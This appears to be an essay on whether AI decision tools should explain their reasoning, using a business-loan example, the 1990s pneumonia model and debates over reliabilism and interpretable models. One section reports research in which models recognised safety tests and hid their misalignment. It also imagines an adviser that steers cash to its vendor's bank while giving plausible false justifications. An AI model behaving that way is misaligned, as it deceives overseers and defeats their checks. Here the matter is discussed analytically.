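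Explanation tools serve due process better than Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow. They doubt that these tools produce what the law counts as an explanation, because a legal reason normally appeals to a rule or principle broader than the case. An owner who is told "low month-end balances" learns only a factor, not how low is too low or why it matters. Still, he can reply that he pays his staff on the last day of the month, which he wouldn't know to say after a bare refusal. But if the tool names the wrong factor, he will waste his appeal on something that never counted against him.

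Respect for agency applies to both the owner and the credit officer. Giving the owner reasons treats him as someone who can assess and respond to them, and acting for reasons is part of what makes the officer's decision her own. A machine-written list of reasons does little for either of them unless she has considered it and is prepared to defend it. If she signs a letter giving reasons that played no part in her thinking, it only appears to be an answer from the bank.

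Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry about the last purpose, authority. A clear, polite letter will probably make the owner readier to accept the refusal, and can do so even if its reasons are false. Without the other three purposes, an explanation could become a way to get people to trust a system that hasn't earned it. They conclude that regulators should reconsider the right to explanation and look for alternatives. The law already doesn't always require reasons. Jurors, for example, don't have to give any, because deliberating with one another restrains their judgment instead.

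### Advisers that reason like lawyers

One reply is to build legal reasoning into the adviser, so that the reasons help produce the recommendation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which Lazar co-wrote, doesn't answer the four-purposes objection directly, but it describes research that could support this reply. It calls for AI systems to comply with legal rules and to use legal methods in hard cases, such as comparing a case with earlier decisions or applying settled principles to interpret an ambiguous text. Fear of an appeal court disciplines an official's reasoning, and the adviser's design would serve some of the same purpose.

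Suppose the bank used a language model to read the joinery firm's file. The model might recommend approval, citing the rule in the bank's lending policy that low month-end balances are a warning sign unless regular wages explain them. The credit officer could check this against the policy and the bank statements, then adopt the reasons as her own. If the model recommended refusal, the owner could argue that it had misread the policy. An explanation of this kind is much closer to what the law means by a reason than a list of inputs is.

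It is still mostly a research programme. Kolt and colleagues concede that AI systems can't yet make the complex normative judgments that reasoning from precedent requires, and they present legal alignment as a minimum that doesn't replace regulating the companies involved. The approach also doesn't help with a network that only outputs a number. A language model could write a legally sound argument that had little to do with what produced its recommendation. The credit officer might still find the argument useful, but the bank couldn't put it in a notice that must give the real reasons for a refusal.

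Buijsman thinks today's explanations mostly fall short of what Vredenburgh and Lazar want, so a strict requirement would keep AI out of high-risk decisions. He would instead have institutions avoid systems that leave humans merely checking outputs, and make sure that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque AI. The bank could use its network to pick out firms that need a closer look and have the credit officer decide from their accounts. She would then have her own reasons to give the owner, provided she didn't just search the accounts for something to support the network's flag.

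## The case that reasons are needed to catch errors and hidden aims

Even a bank that cared only about its loan losses might want its adviser's reasons, because they could help it lose less money. Buijsman makes this argument to people who think a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. He points out that the outcomes they care about are not the same as the adviser's accuracy, since a credit officer sees the 12% estimate and then decides on the loan. If she overrules good estimates and accepts bad ones, the bank gains nothing from the network's accuracy, and a number without reasons gives her little help in judging which estimates are good. The bank also has to find and fix the adviser's mistakes for as long as it uses the system.

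Buijsman adds that giving and following reasons is hard mental work, and that people probably wouldn't do it in important decisions unless it improved those decisions. This is weak support, since the practice might have survived just because people like being given reasons. Examining a mistake that reasons exposed is a better way to judge the argument.

### The pneumonia model

In the 1990s a research team centred on Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. They had the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, with 46 facts about each, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 of these cases and tested them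 on the other 4,352.

About 11% of the patients died. Among the roughly 30% whom each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died, so by this measure every model looked useful.

One of the eight was a neural network. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that networks were the project's most accurate models. It scores each model by the chance that the model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact a fixed weight. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

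Another of the eight models consisted of if-then rules that anyone could read. One rule rated patients under 23 as low risk if they had enough oxygen in their blood. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that this model also learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, so the team asked them about the rule. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and get help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the team wanted to use the model to decide who could stay at home, and a model that rated asthma patients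 as low risk might have kept them from the treatment that was saving them.

The accuracy tests missed this because the test patients had all been in hospital too. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 5 in 100 asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 25 in 100 would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is exactly right about the patients in the test set. The 20 extra deaths happen only after a hospital acts on the prediction and sends patients home, so the old records can't include them. More records of the same kind would just confirm the 5%.

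A bank could make the same mistake. If it had always required personal guarantees from new restaurants and checked their accounts every month, few of them would have defaulted. Its network would learn to rate new restaurants as safe, and the bank might then lend to them without the guarantees and checks.

The team assumed from the rules that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern, though nobody had seen it in the network. They could have fixed the asthma problem in several ways, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they gave up on the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. It might, for example, have also rated pregnant women as low risk because they got extra care. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

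Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same data with a newer kind of readable model. It gives each fact its own curve, adds a few terms for pairs of facts, and sums the results, so a doctor can inspect each part separately. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It found the asthma pattern again and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer than others. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The rules from the 1990s had not revealed the lung disease or chest pain patterns, so the team had been right to worry about faults they couldn't see.

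### Could a better test have caught it?

Some critics think the model's real fault was its target. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that the doctors needed to know what would happen if they sent a patient home, but the model predicted what would happen under the usual care. Changing the weight on asthma doesn't fix that problem for patients without asthma. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) similarly says that the model should have predicted the risk of death if every patient received care of the same quality.

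Caruana partly agrees. He points out that an insurer estimating its future costs would want the asthma pattern left in, because asthma patients did die less often. The pattern is dangerous only if someone uses it to decide whom to admit. He also warns that deleting asthma from the data doesn't solve the problem, presumably because other facts in the records, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information.

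The researchers who built the rules had noticed the underlying problem. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned that using a model built only from hospital patients means assuming that those it rates as low risk would do no worse at home. They planned to check this against data that included people treated at home. Cooper and colleagues also wanted careful validation, preferably through randomised trials.

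So people could have noticed a problem by thinking carefully about the data, without reading a rule. But a general warning about hospital patients doesn't tell a doctor which of them are in danger, and a trial would have identified them by sending some asthma patients home. The rule showed which patients were at risk before anyone was harmed.

Reading a model can also miss errors, because people notice only what surprises them. The team questioned the asthma rule because it sounded wrong, but they could easily have accepted an equally misleading rule that sounded plausible.

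### What the credit officer could do with reasons

Reasons can also show a reviewer whether something the adviser didn't know matters to its recommendation. The credit officer could see from a list of inputs that the network had no information about the bankruptcy of the joinery firm's largest customer. But suppose she also knows that wages explain the firm's low month-end balances. This gives her grounds to set the 12% estimate aside if the low balances drove it, but is irrelevant if the firm's debts did.

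The owner can help to find mistakes too. If he agrees with every figure in his file but thinks the bank has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, correcting the data won't help him. Buijsman thinks nothing can replace an explanation in such cases, because the owner can't answer an argument he hasn't heard. Buijsman considers a scheme by Henin and Le Métayer in which the owner could propose a different rule for deciding loans, which somebody would then test against the adviser's. He objects that nobody knows exactly where an opaque model draws the line between approval and refusal, so it would be hard to say what the new rule changes or why it is better. That objection seems too strong, because the bank could try both rules on its past loans and see which one predicted defaults better, though it still wouldn't learn what the network had got wrong about this firm.

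After a mistake, an explanation might show the bank what to repair. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. That cause was easy to guess without a special tool, but Buijsman expects most mistakes to be subtler, so engineers would benefit from knowing the cause. He admits that his hope for targeted repairs may be "wishful thinking", because engineers can do little to a neural network except retrain it on different data. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have found parts of a language model that produce particular behaviour and can change the behaviour by changing those parts, but not always as intended. The pneumonia team's repair was easy because logistic regression has a single weight for asthma.

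A bank could also use explanations to judge when to stop relying on its adviser. If large manufacturers started paying their suppliers after 60 days instead of 30, healthy joinery firms would run short of cash at the end of the month, and the network would rate them as riskier than they are. If the bank knew that the network relied on month-end balances, it could suspect the estimates straight away. If it only compared estimates with defaults, it might never find the error, because it would refuse to lend to many of these firms and never learn that they would have repaid.

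Mistakes in the other direction do show up eventually, but they can be expensive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a warning by insurance supervisors that an opaque model could underprice risks without anyone noticing and eventually hurt insurers' profits. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people who saw only a chatbot's answers kept relying on it after it became less accurate. Explanations seemed to make this less likely.

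His argument is a prediction about results, so he accepts that somebody who cares only about outcomes should use an opaque system if, despite these difficulties, it still leads to better decisions than a less accurate one that people can understand. He also acknowledges that explanations made little or no difference to people's decisions in most experiments, which he blames on explanation methods that don't give people real understanding of the system.

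### When the adviser knows more than the reviewer

The doctors could judge the asthma rule because they had knowledge about asthma that the model lacked. A reviewer doesn't have that advantage when her adviser is much more capable than she is.

Suppose the bank uses an adviser that is far better than its own staff at managing the bank's cash and investments. The adviser recommends selling a large holding of government bonds that the bank's treasurer would have kept. If she follows the adviser only when she already agrees with it, the bank gets little benefit from its greater ability, but if she follows it every time, she isn't reviewing its advice. She can't rely on her own opinion of the bonds to decide whether to sell, because brilliant advice and terrible advice might look equally strange to her.

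She could rely on the adviser's record, which protects well against ordinary mistakes but less well against an adviser that serves some aim other than the bank's. (An "aim" here means a result that the adviser's outputs tend to bring about because of its training, whether or not it wants anything.) For example, its developers might have rewarded it for advice that treasurers approved of. Treasurers usually approve of good advice, so during years of calm markets it would recommend much the same things as an adviser that aimed to keep the bank safe. The two might give different advice only in a crisis, when the safe course is unwelcome.

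Institutions have a similar problem with human experts, whose work they can't fully observe or judge. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and Kolt and colleagues note that people trying to align AI with human interests face it too. The pneumonia model was a mild case. Its makers trained it to predict deaths under the usual care and the doctors wanted something else, but nothing was hiding the difference.

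Advanced AI systems might hide their misalignment. Kolt and colleagues cite recent research, some of it by AI companies, in which models recognised that they were undergoing safety tests and at times concealed that they were misaligned. This makes a good test record less reassuring, since a system that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. The research doesn't show that any bank's AI adviser has misled its users.

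Reasons could let the treasurer check an argument she couldn't have come up with herself, much as a student can follow a proof she would never have found. The adviser might say that the bonds would lose a fifth of their value if interest rates rose by two percentage points, and that the bank would have to sell them at a loss if its ten largest depositors withdrew their money. She can check both claims against the bank's figures. But not all expertise breaks down into steps like these. If the recommendation rests on thousands of faint signals in market data, there may be no short argument for her to check.

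Checking arguments also works better for catching errors than for catching hidden aims. Suppose any of five banks would be a good place to deposit the spare cash, and the adviser always recommends the one its vendor owns. It could give a sound justification every time. The treasurer would discover the favouritism only from an explanation of what actually produced the choice, or from a pattern across many recommendations. The more capable the adviser is, the harder such an explanation may be for her to follow, and the better the adviser may be at writing convincing reasons that had nothing to do with its choice.

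### When the reasons are false

The case for reasons therefore depends on whether they are true, or at least on whether the reviewer can check them. If the treasurer only wants to know whether to sell the bonds, a justification she can verify is enough, however the model arrived at its advice. But to find a misleading pattern, repair a model or uncover a hidden aim, she needs a faithful explanation, because those tasks depend on what the model actually does.

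One objection is that false reasons are worse than none. A credit officer who sees only "12%" knows that she doesn't know where it came from. If she also sees a list of sensible but wrong reasons, she may stop looking. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that post hoc explanations can mislead people in this way. If the pneumonia network had come with a tool that listed age, cancer and blood pressure as its main factors, the doctors would have been reassured and might have sent asthma patients home. This could have happened even with an accurate list, if asthma ranked just below the factors shown.

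Defenders of explanations can reply that a reviewer should treat a stated reason as a claim to test. Sometimes the test is simple. The pneumonia team could have run the network twice on the same patient, once with asthma recorded and once without, to see whether the predicted risk fell. Doing this for each of the 46 facts and showing the doctors the results might well have exposed the asthma problem in the network itself. But 46 facts make 1,035 pairs, and the effect of one fact can depend on several others, so these tests would not have ruled out every hidden fault.

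Such a test is harder to run on a language model that writes its own reasons, because a reason like "the firm's management seems overstretched" may not correspond to any single input that the bank can change. If the bank can't check the reasons and has no evidence that they are faithful, it may get better results without them, because the credit officer would at least know that she had to look at the accounts herself.

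## The case that proven reliability is enough

A credit officer who can't check an AI adviser's reasons can still find out how often it has been right. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that is what the bank most needs to know. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief or recommendation is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. People were justified in believing what they saw long before anybody knew how the retina works. Likewise, the bank could be justified in believing the 12% estimate if the network's estimates have usually been accurate, even though nobody at the bank can say how it reached this one.

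### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best-known argument comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, give the older example of citrus fruit, which probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why it helped. Doctors were right to use these treatments because there was evidence that they worked, and waiting for an explanation would have led to more deaths.

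An explanation can also do harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would leave less cancer behind. The theory was easy to understand, but it was wrong. Trials eventually showed that women lived just as long after less drastic operations.

London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, they shouldn't rank explanation above accuracy. Suppose an opaque model finds 95 of every 100 cancers in a set of scans and an interpretable one finds 90. A hospital system that sees 1,000 cancers a year would miss 50 more of them by choosing the interpretable model. London also argues, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at such tasks and undervalue statistical methods that often beat them.

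Critics have called the preference for interpretable AI a "lethal prejudice." *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that preferring accuracy over interpretability could also be lethal, because an accurate model helps nobody if doctors ignore or misread it. The next section covers the dispute over whether interpretable models are less accurate.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that drugs are different from decisions. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it, for instance because it helped similar patients in trials. But this concedes a lot to London, since the credit officer could equally say that she followed the adviser because its estimates were accurate for similar firms. The credit officer still lacks anything like a diagnosis, which gives the doctor grounds for thinking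 that this particular patient has the illness the drug treats.

Reliabilists can also argue that their view is fair. Buijsman compares it with John Rawls's account of criminal trials. On that account, a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court followed that procedure. By the same reasoning, the bank treats the joinery firm fairly if it applies a sufficiently accurate procedure to every applicant, even if it sometimes refuses a firm that would have repaid.

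### What makes a system reliable

An adviser could have a good record by luck, so reliabilists need to say what other evidence counts. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version called computational reliabilism. They argue, for example, that medical staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a system that usually gets doses right, and that four kinds of evidence can show that it does.

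Developers compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They also test its robustness, meaning whether a result reflects something real or is just a quirk of the model. The bank could do this by retraining its network on a slightly different set of past loans and checking whether the joinery firm still came out near 12%. The other two kinds of evidence are such systems' past successes and failures, and expert judgment.

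Expert judgment makes this standard more demanding than a test of accuracy. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test and still not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is no evidence of crime. But to apply the standard, experts have to know what the system relies on, which is much less obvious when the input is a loan file with dozens of figures than when it is only a photograph. Durán and Jongsma themselves would count some insight into a model's workings as further evidence of its reliability.

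They deny that such insight is enough on its own. A doctor might use a tool that highlights the parts of a scan that mattered to a model. The tool is another algorithm, so she needs a reason to trust its highlighting. If only a third algorithm could supply that reason, the explanations would never end. Buijsman replies that they can end because people can check some of them directly, for instance by changing an input and running the model again.

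Accuracy figures also mean little unless people know exactly what a system predicts. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, which found 44 definitions of the condition. Depending on the definition, the injury could be fairly harmless or fatal. Similarly, the credit officer needs to know whether "default" means bankruptcy or a payment 90 days late.

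Durán and Jongsma think that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its prediction, but that doctors still have to decide how to act on it. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they are putting safety first.

### Other ways to do what explanations do

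People want explanations for reasons besides trust. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that there are better ways to achieve most of these aims, and Buijsman's 2023 paper goes through her arguments.

One aim is to prevent discrimination, which Krishnan would look for in the training data and the outcomes. The bank could compare refusal rates for firms in different districts, or invent pairs of loan files that differ only in the owner's name and see whether the estimates differ. Neither test requires knowing how the network works. Buijsman mostly agrees but notes that such tests may not catch every problem. Krishnan accepts that interpretability can be one useful tool among many.

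Another aim is to combine the adviser's judgment with a person's. Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features each of them used. Suppose the credit officer visited the joinery firm's workshop and thought the business looked shaky, and the network reached the same conclusion from bank records alone. Their agreement is stronger evidence because they used different information. If both had looked at the same balances, it would mainly suggest that the officer reads balances well.

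Knowing that the network used the same figures as the officer is less helpful when they disagree. If she thinks the risk is 5% and the network estimates 12%, she still can't tell which estimate is right. Buijsman points out that people normally settle such disputes by asking each other why. Krishnan might suggest checking whether the firm is unlike those in the training data, but a network can be right about an unusual firm, and the officer can't tell from this check when it is.

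A reliabilist could answer that the bank can look up past cases in which an officer and the network disagreed by this much and see whose estimates were closer. That is a good answer if the bank has hundreds of such cases and made the loans anyway, but it doesn't help with the first disagreement of its kind.

### A double standard?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop neural networks, doubts that true explanations of their outputs will be simple. In 2018 he told the magazine Wired that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations, and that they should judge AI systems by how they perform. He gives his technical argument in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), where he imagines a yes-or-no question on which 600,000 weak patterns in the data favour "yes" and 300,000 equally weak ones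 favour "no". The answer is clearly "yes", but the only full explanation is the whole set of patterns.

Hinton calls this an extreme case. A rough summary, such as "most of the evidence about cash flow points to default", might still be true and useful. But if his argument holds for many real problems, a law requiring short and complete reasons will lead to false ones.

People may not be much better at explaining their own choices. In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The participants failed to notice about three quarters of the swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Many gave reasons anyway,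 and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) draw on findings that human decision-making is opaque to argue against holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than people. They also reject the assumption that human decisions can really be inspected. If a credit officer's file note might be an explanation she made up afterwards, it seems unfair to reject a neural network because it can't provide a better one.

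The experiment doesn't show that all human reasons are invented. Choosing between two strangers' faces takes a few seconds and affects hardly anything, whereas a credit officer works from documents that a colleague can read. The findings could also justify demanding more from people, as banks already do when they require a second signature on a large loan.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend the double standard, arguing that in some situations algorithms should have to be more transparent than people. Automated transport, one of their concerns, shows why this might be reasonable. If a driver crashes and says she took the bend too fast, that explains roughly what went wrong and how she could avoid it next time. If an automated car crashes because it misclassified the road as clear, engineers still don't know what to repair, and every car with the same software might make the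 same mistake. Similarly, a fault in the bank's network affects every applicant, whereas a careless credit officer affects only her own files.

### How many cases prove reliability

Reliabilism is only useful to an institution that can gather enough evidence of reliability. If an adviser fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean record, the institution can rule out with 95% confidence any failure rate that would have made that record less than 5% likely. The borderline rate solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

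After 100 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. It takes about 3,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%, or about 4,700 cases if one of them is a failure. A large lender might make 3,000 decisions within weeks, but a central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year would take 375 years to make that many. After ten years without a failure, the bank's AI adviser could still be giving bad recommendations nearly 4% of the time, or once every three or four years.

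The lender's position is worse than it would appear from these numbers. It decides within weeks but may wait a year or more to see who repays. The cases also aren't independent, since all the borrowers live through the same economy. A network that works only while unemployment is low could succeed 3,000 times in a row and then fail hundreds of times at once.

It isn't always clear what counts as a failure, either. If the joinery firm got its loan and repaid it, this wouldn't show that the 12% estimate was wrong, which is why outcomes analysis looks at many firms together. Among 500 independent firms with a true default risk of 12%, between 46 and 74 would usually default. A risk of 10% would produce about 50 defaults and a risk of 14% about 70, both within that range, so even 500 loans aren't enough to tell these risks apart reliably.

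Reliabilists could object that 0.1% is an absurd standard for a central bank, because no human committee has met it, and that the adviser only has to do better than the committee. If the committee gets one decision in five wrong and the adviser one in ten, the bank would still need about 200 decisions, or 25 years, for a good chance of detecting the difference. People would also have to agree on which decisions were wrong, and economists still argue about interest rates set decades ago.

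Central bankers have short track records too, but institutions don't rely on those records alone. Committee members argue with one another, and many central banks publish their reasoning so that outsiders can criticise it. When a track record is too short to show whom to trust, people already rely on reasons.

### Testing on the past and on invented cases

Back-testing is a quicker way to build a record. The central bank could give the adviser the data that was available before each past meeting and compare its advice with what happened. This might produce hundreds of cases, but few of the hardest ones, because the United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. The bank can also observe only the results of the rates it actually set, so if the adviser would have raised rates in a month when the bank cut them, the bank can't check what would have happened. And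 a language model may have been trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis, so good advice about 2008 might come from memorization.

Simulation can test an adviser on thousands of crises, including kinds that have never happened. But 3,000 runs without a failure show only that the adviser rarely fails in the simulator. This is good evidence of real-world reliability if the simulator is built on well-tested physics, as flight simulators are. A simulated economy depends on economists' assumptions about how households and banks react, and an adviser could do well by exploiting a false one. Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for proving reliability, because one disastrous recommendation might be enough to reject an adviser.

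### When conditions change

Even a long record of reliability may not apply to new conditions. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die. One of the strong signs it used was a visit from a priest. The model could be accurate for years and then start to fail if the hospital's chaplains began visiting every patient.

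The comparison with drugs is weaker here. Pierce and colleagues quote an objection from *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Reliability can also vary by place. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-advice system, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats whether a model will work in new settings as one of the main problems that opacity creates.

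The history of scurvy shows that a remedy can also stop working when people don't know why it worked. The Royal Navy had a century of evidence for citrus juice but didn't know which part of it mattered. In the 1860s it replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had made voyages shorter, so hardly anyone noticed the difference until scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875.

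The reliabilist's best answer is to approve advisers as regulators approve drugs, for specific uses and with continued monitoring. A hospital would test a model on its own patients before relying on it and stop using it if its accuracy fell. Under this rule, nobody could have used the pneumonia model to send patients home without first testing it for that purpose. Testers don't need to know how a model works, but they do need to notice when its use or setting has changed. Monitoring also protects people only if it catches mistakes before they do much damage.

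### Which advice the argument covers

The case for relying on a track record is strongest when an institution faces the same kind of question thousands of times and soon learns the right answer. Abgrall and colleagues mention a commercial index that warns anaesthetists of low blood pressure during surgery. The index combines many features of the pulse wave and has no simple physiological explanation, but anaesthetists can see from the patient's blood pressure within minutes whether a warning was right. Even in a case like this, the track record has to come from good tests. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued in the journal *Anesthesiology* in 2022 that the developers had selected their test data in a way that made the index look better than it was.

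The institution and the people affected should also agree on what counts as success, as doctors and patients usually do but a bank and its applicants may not. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which the public put accuracy ahead of explanations for stroke diagnosis but cared more about explanations in criminal justice. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison with drugs, except for medical choices that depend on a patient's values or involve sharing scarce resources. Blackman reviews the medical debate and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

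Business loans only partly meet these conditions. The bank has many cases and eventually sees which borrowers default, but it doesn't learn whether the firms it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting some losses. That would give it good reason to trust the network's estimates in an economy like the present one.

Reliability is hard to prove for advice on interest rates, because rate decisions are rare, their effects take a year or more to appear, and the economy may have changed by then. A central bank could still use an opaque model for frequent forecasts, such as next month's inflation, and compare each one with the published figure. For advice on the rate itself, it would need arguments that its committee could examine.

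## The case for using only models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, such as scorecards and short lists of rules, and stop trying to explain opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University who has worked on models for healthcare, criminal justice, lending and New York City's power grid. She would have the bank replace its opaque network, whereas reliabilists and their critics mostly assume the bank will keep it and argue about how far to trust it.

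She argues in part that post hoc explanations can't be fully faithful. If an explanation matched the network perfectly, the bank could use it to make decisions and wouldn't need the network. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an explanation that cites a borrower's stable employment when the model never used it.

Rudin also gives practical reasons, using COMPAS, the risk tool from the *Loomis* case, as an example. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects that many of them don't know this. The tool also requires more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of these facts at random, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file.

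Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and she thinks people could probably follow it if the vendor published it. So the comparison is a good argument against paying for a secret formula, though it doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network.

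### Scoring the joinery firm by hand

Doctors and parole boards have used scorecards for decades, usually with points that somebody chose by judgment. Rudin and her colleagues have written programs that choose the questions and the points from data. The programs look for the model with the lowest value of

error on past cases + λ × number of questions or rules,

where λ is the accuracy the user will give up to make the model shorter. If λ is 0.01 and error means the share of wrong predictions, the program adds a rule only if it prevents at least one more mistake per hundred cases.

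Finding the best scorecard is hard. With 20 possible questions and whole-number points from −10 to 10, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ scorecards to choose from. Rudin reports that RiskSLIM, one of these programs, can find the best one or come close within minutes if there aren't too many possible questions.

Here is an invented scorecard for business loans:

| Fact about the firm | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a loan payment in the past two years | +2 |
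| Month-end balance usually below one week's costs | +1 |
| Debts above half of yearly sales | +1 |
| Less than three years in business | +1 |
| Owns its premises | −1 |

The total gives the risk, and each extra point roughly doubles the odds of default:

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 2% | 3% | 6% | 11% | 20% | 34% | 51% |

Suppose the joinery firm has never missed a payment, has traded for five years and rents its workshop. It gets one point for its low month-end balances and one for its debts. Two points mean an 11% risk, which is above the bank's 8% limit. The bank therefore refuses the loan and cites the balances and debts in its letter to the owner.

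The credit officer can do more with the scorecard than with the network's 12%. She knows that wages explain the low balances. If she takes off the point they added, the risk falls from 11% to 6% and the firm qualifies. She can also see that the scorecard has no question about customers, so the 11% doesn't include the bankruptcy of the firm's largest customer. But the scorecard doesn't show how many points a bankrupt customer should add, or whether she is right to take off the point for low balances, since firms that empty their accounts to pay wages might default more often too.

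### Curves instead of points

A scorecard throws away information. A firm that ends each month with €10 gets the same point as one that falls just short of a week's costs. A generalised additive model keeps the addition but gives each input a curve:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

Here y is 1 if a firm defaults and 0 if it repays, so its expected value E[y] is the chance of default, p. The function g converts p into a number with no upper or lower limit, usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The starting value b0 is the same for every firm. Each x is a fact about the firm, and each f is a curve that converts that fact into an amount to add or subtract.

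Suppose b0 is −2.9, and the joinery firm's curves add 0.6 for its month-end balances and 0.5 for its debts, and subtract 0.2 for its years in business. The sum is −2.0, which converts to a 12% chance of default. Without the 0.6 for balances, the sum would be −2.6 and the chance of default about 7%. The model is a logistic regression if every curve is a straight line, and a scorecard if every curve is a series of steps with whole-number heights.

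An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns its curves by boosting, or building a model from many small corrections. The program starts with a crude estimate and fits a tiny decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one input, such as month-end balance. It adds a small fraction of that tree's correction, moves on to the next input, and cycles through all the inputs thousands of times. Because each tree uses one input, the program can add up all the trees for month-end balance and draw the result as one curve. It can then add a few terms for pairs of inputs, for example if low balances matter more for firms with large debts. Caruana's second pneumonia model had the same form.

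XGBoost, a popular boosting program that lenders use, lets each tree combine several inputs. This can make it more accurate, but the trees no longer add up to one curve per input. Greenwell emphasises in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* that an explainable boosting machine gives exact explanations of its output, whereas explanations of more complicated models are usually approximate.

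An exact explanation may still be long, and a credit officer who could study ten curves probably couldn't study 600. Models that use pairs of inputs make this worse, since 40 inputs form 780 pairs. Researchers are still working on such models, including the one in *BAM* (2026). The curves can also mislead people when inputs move together. If firms with large debts nearly always have low balances, the model can assign most of the risk to either one and predict about equally well. The officer would learn exactly how the model treats balances but not whether low balances cause defaults.

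### Why a simple model might lose little accuracy

Rudin argues that a bank does not necessarily have to give up accuracy to get a model it can read, contrary to what many people assume, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as debts and missed payments.

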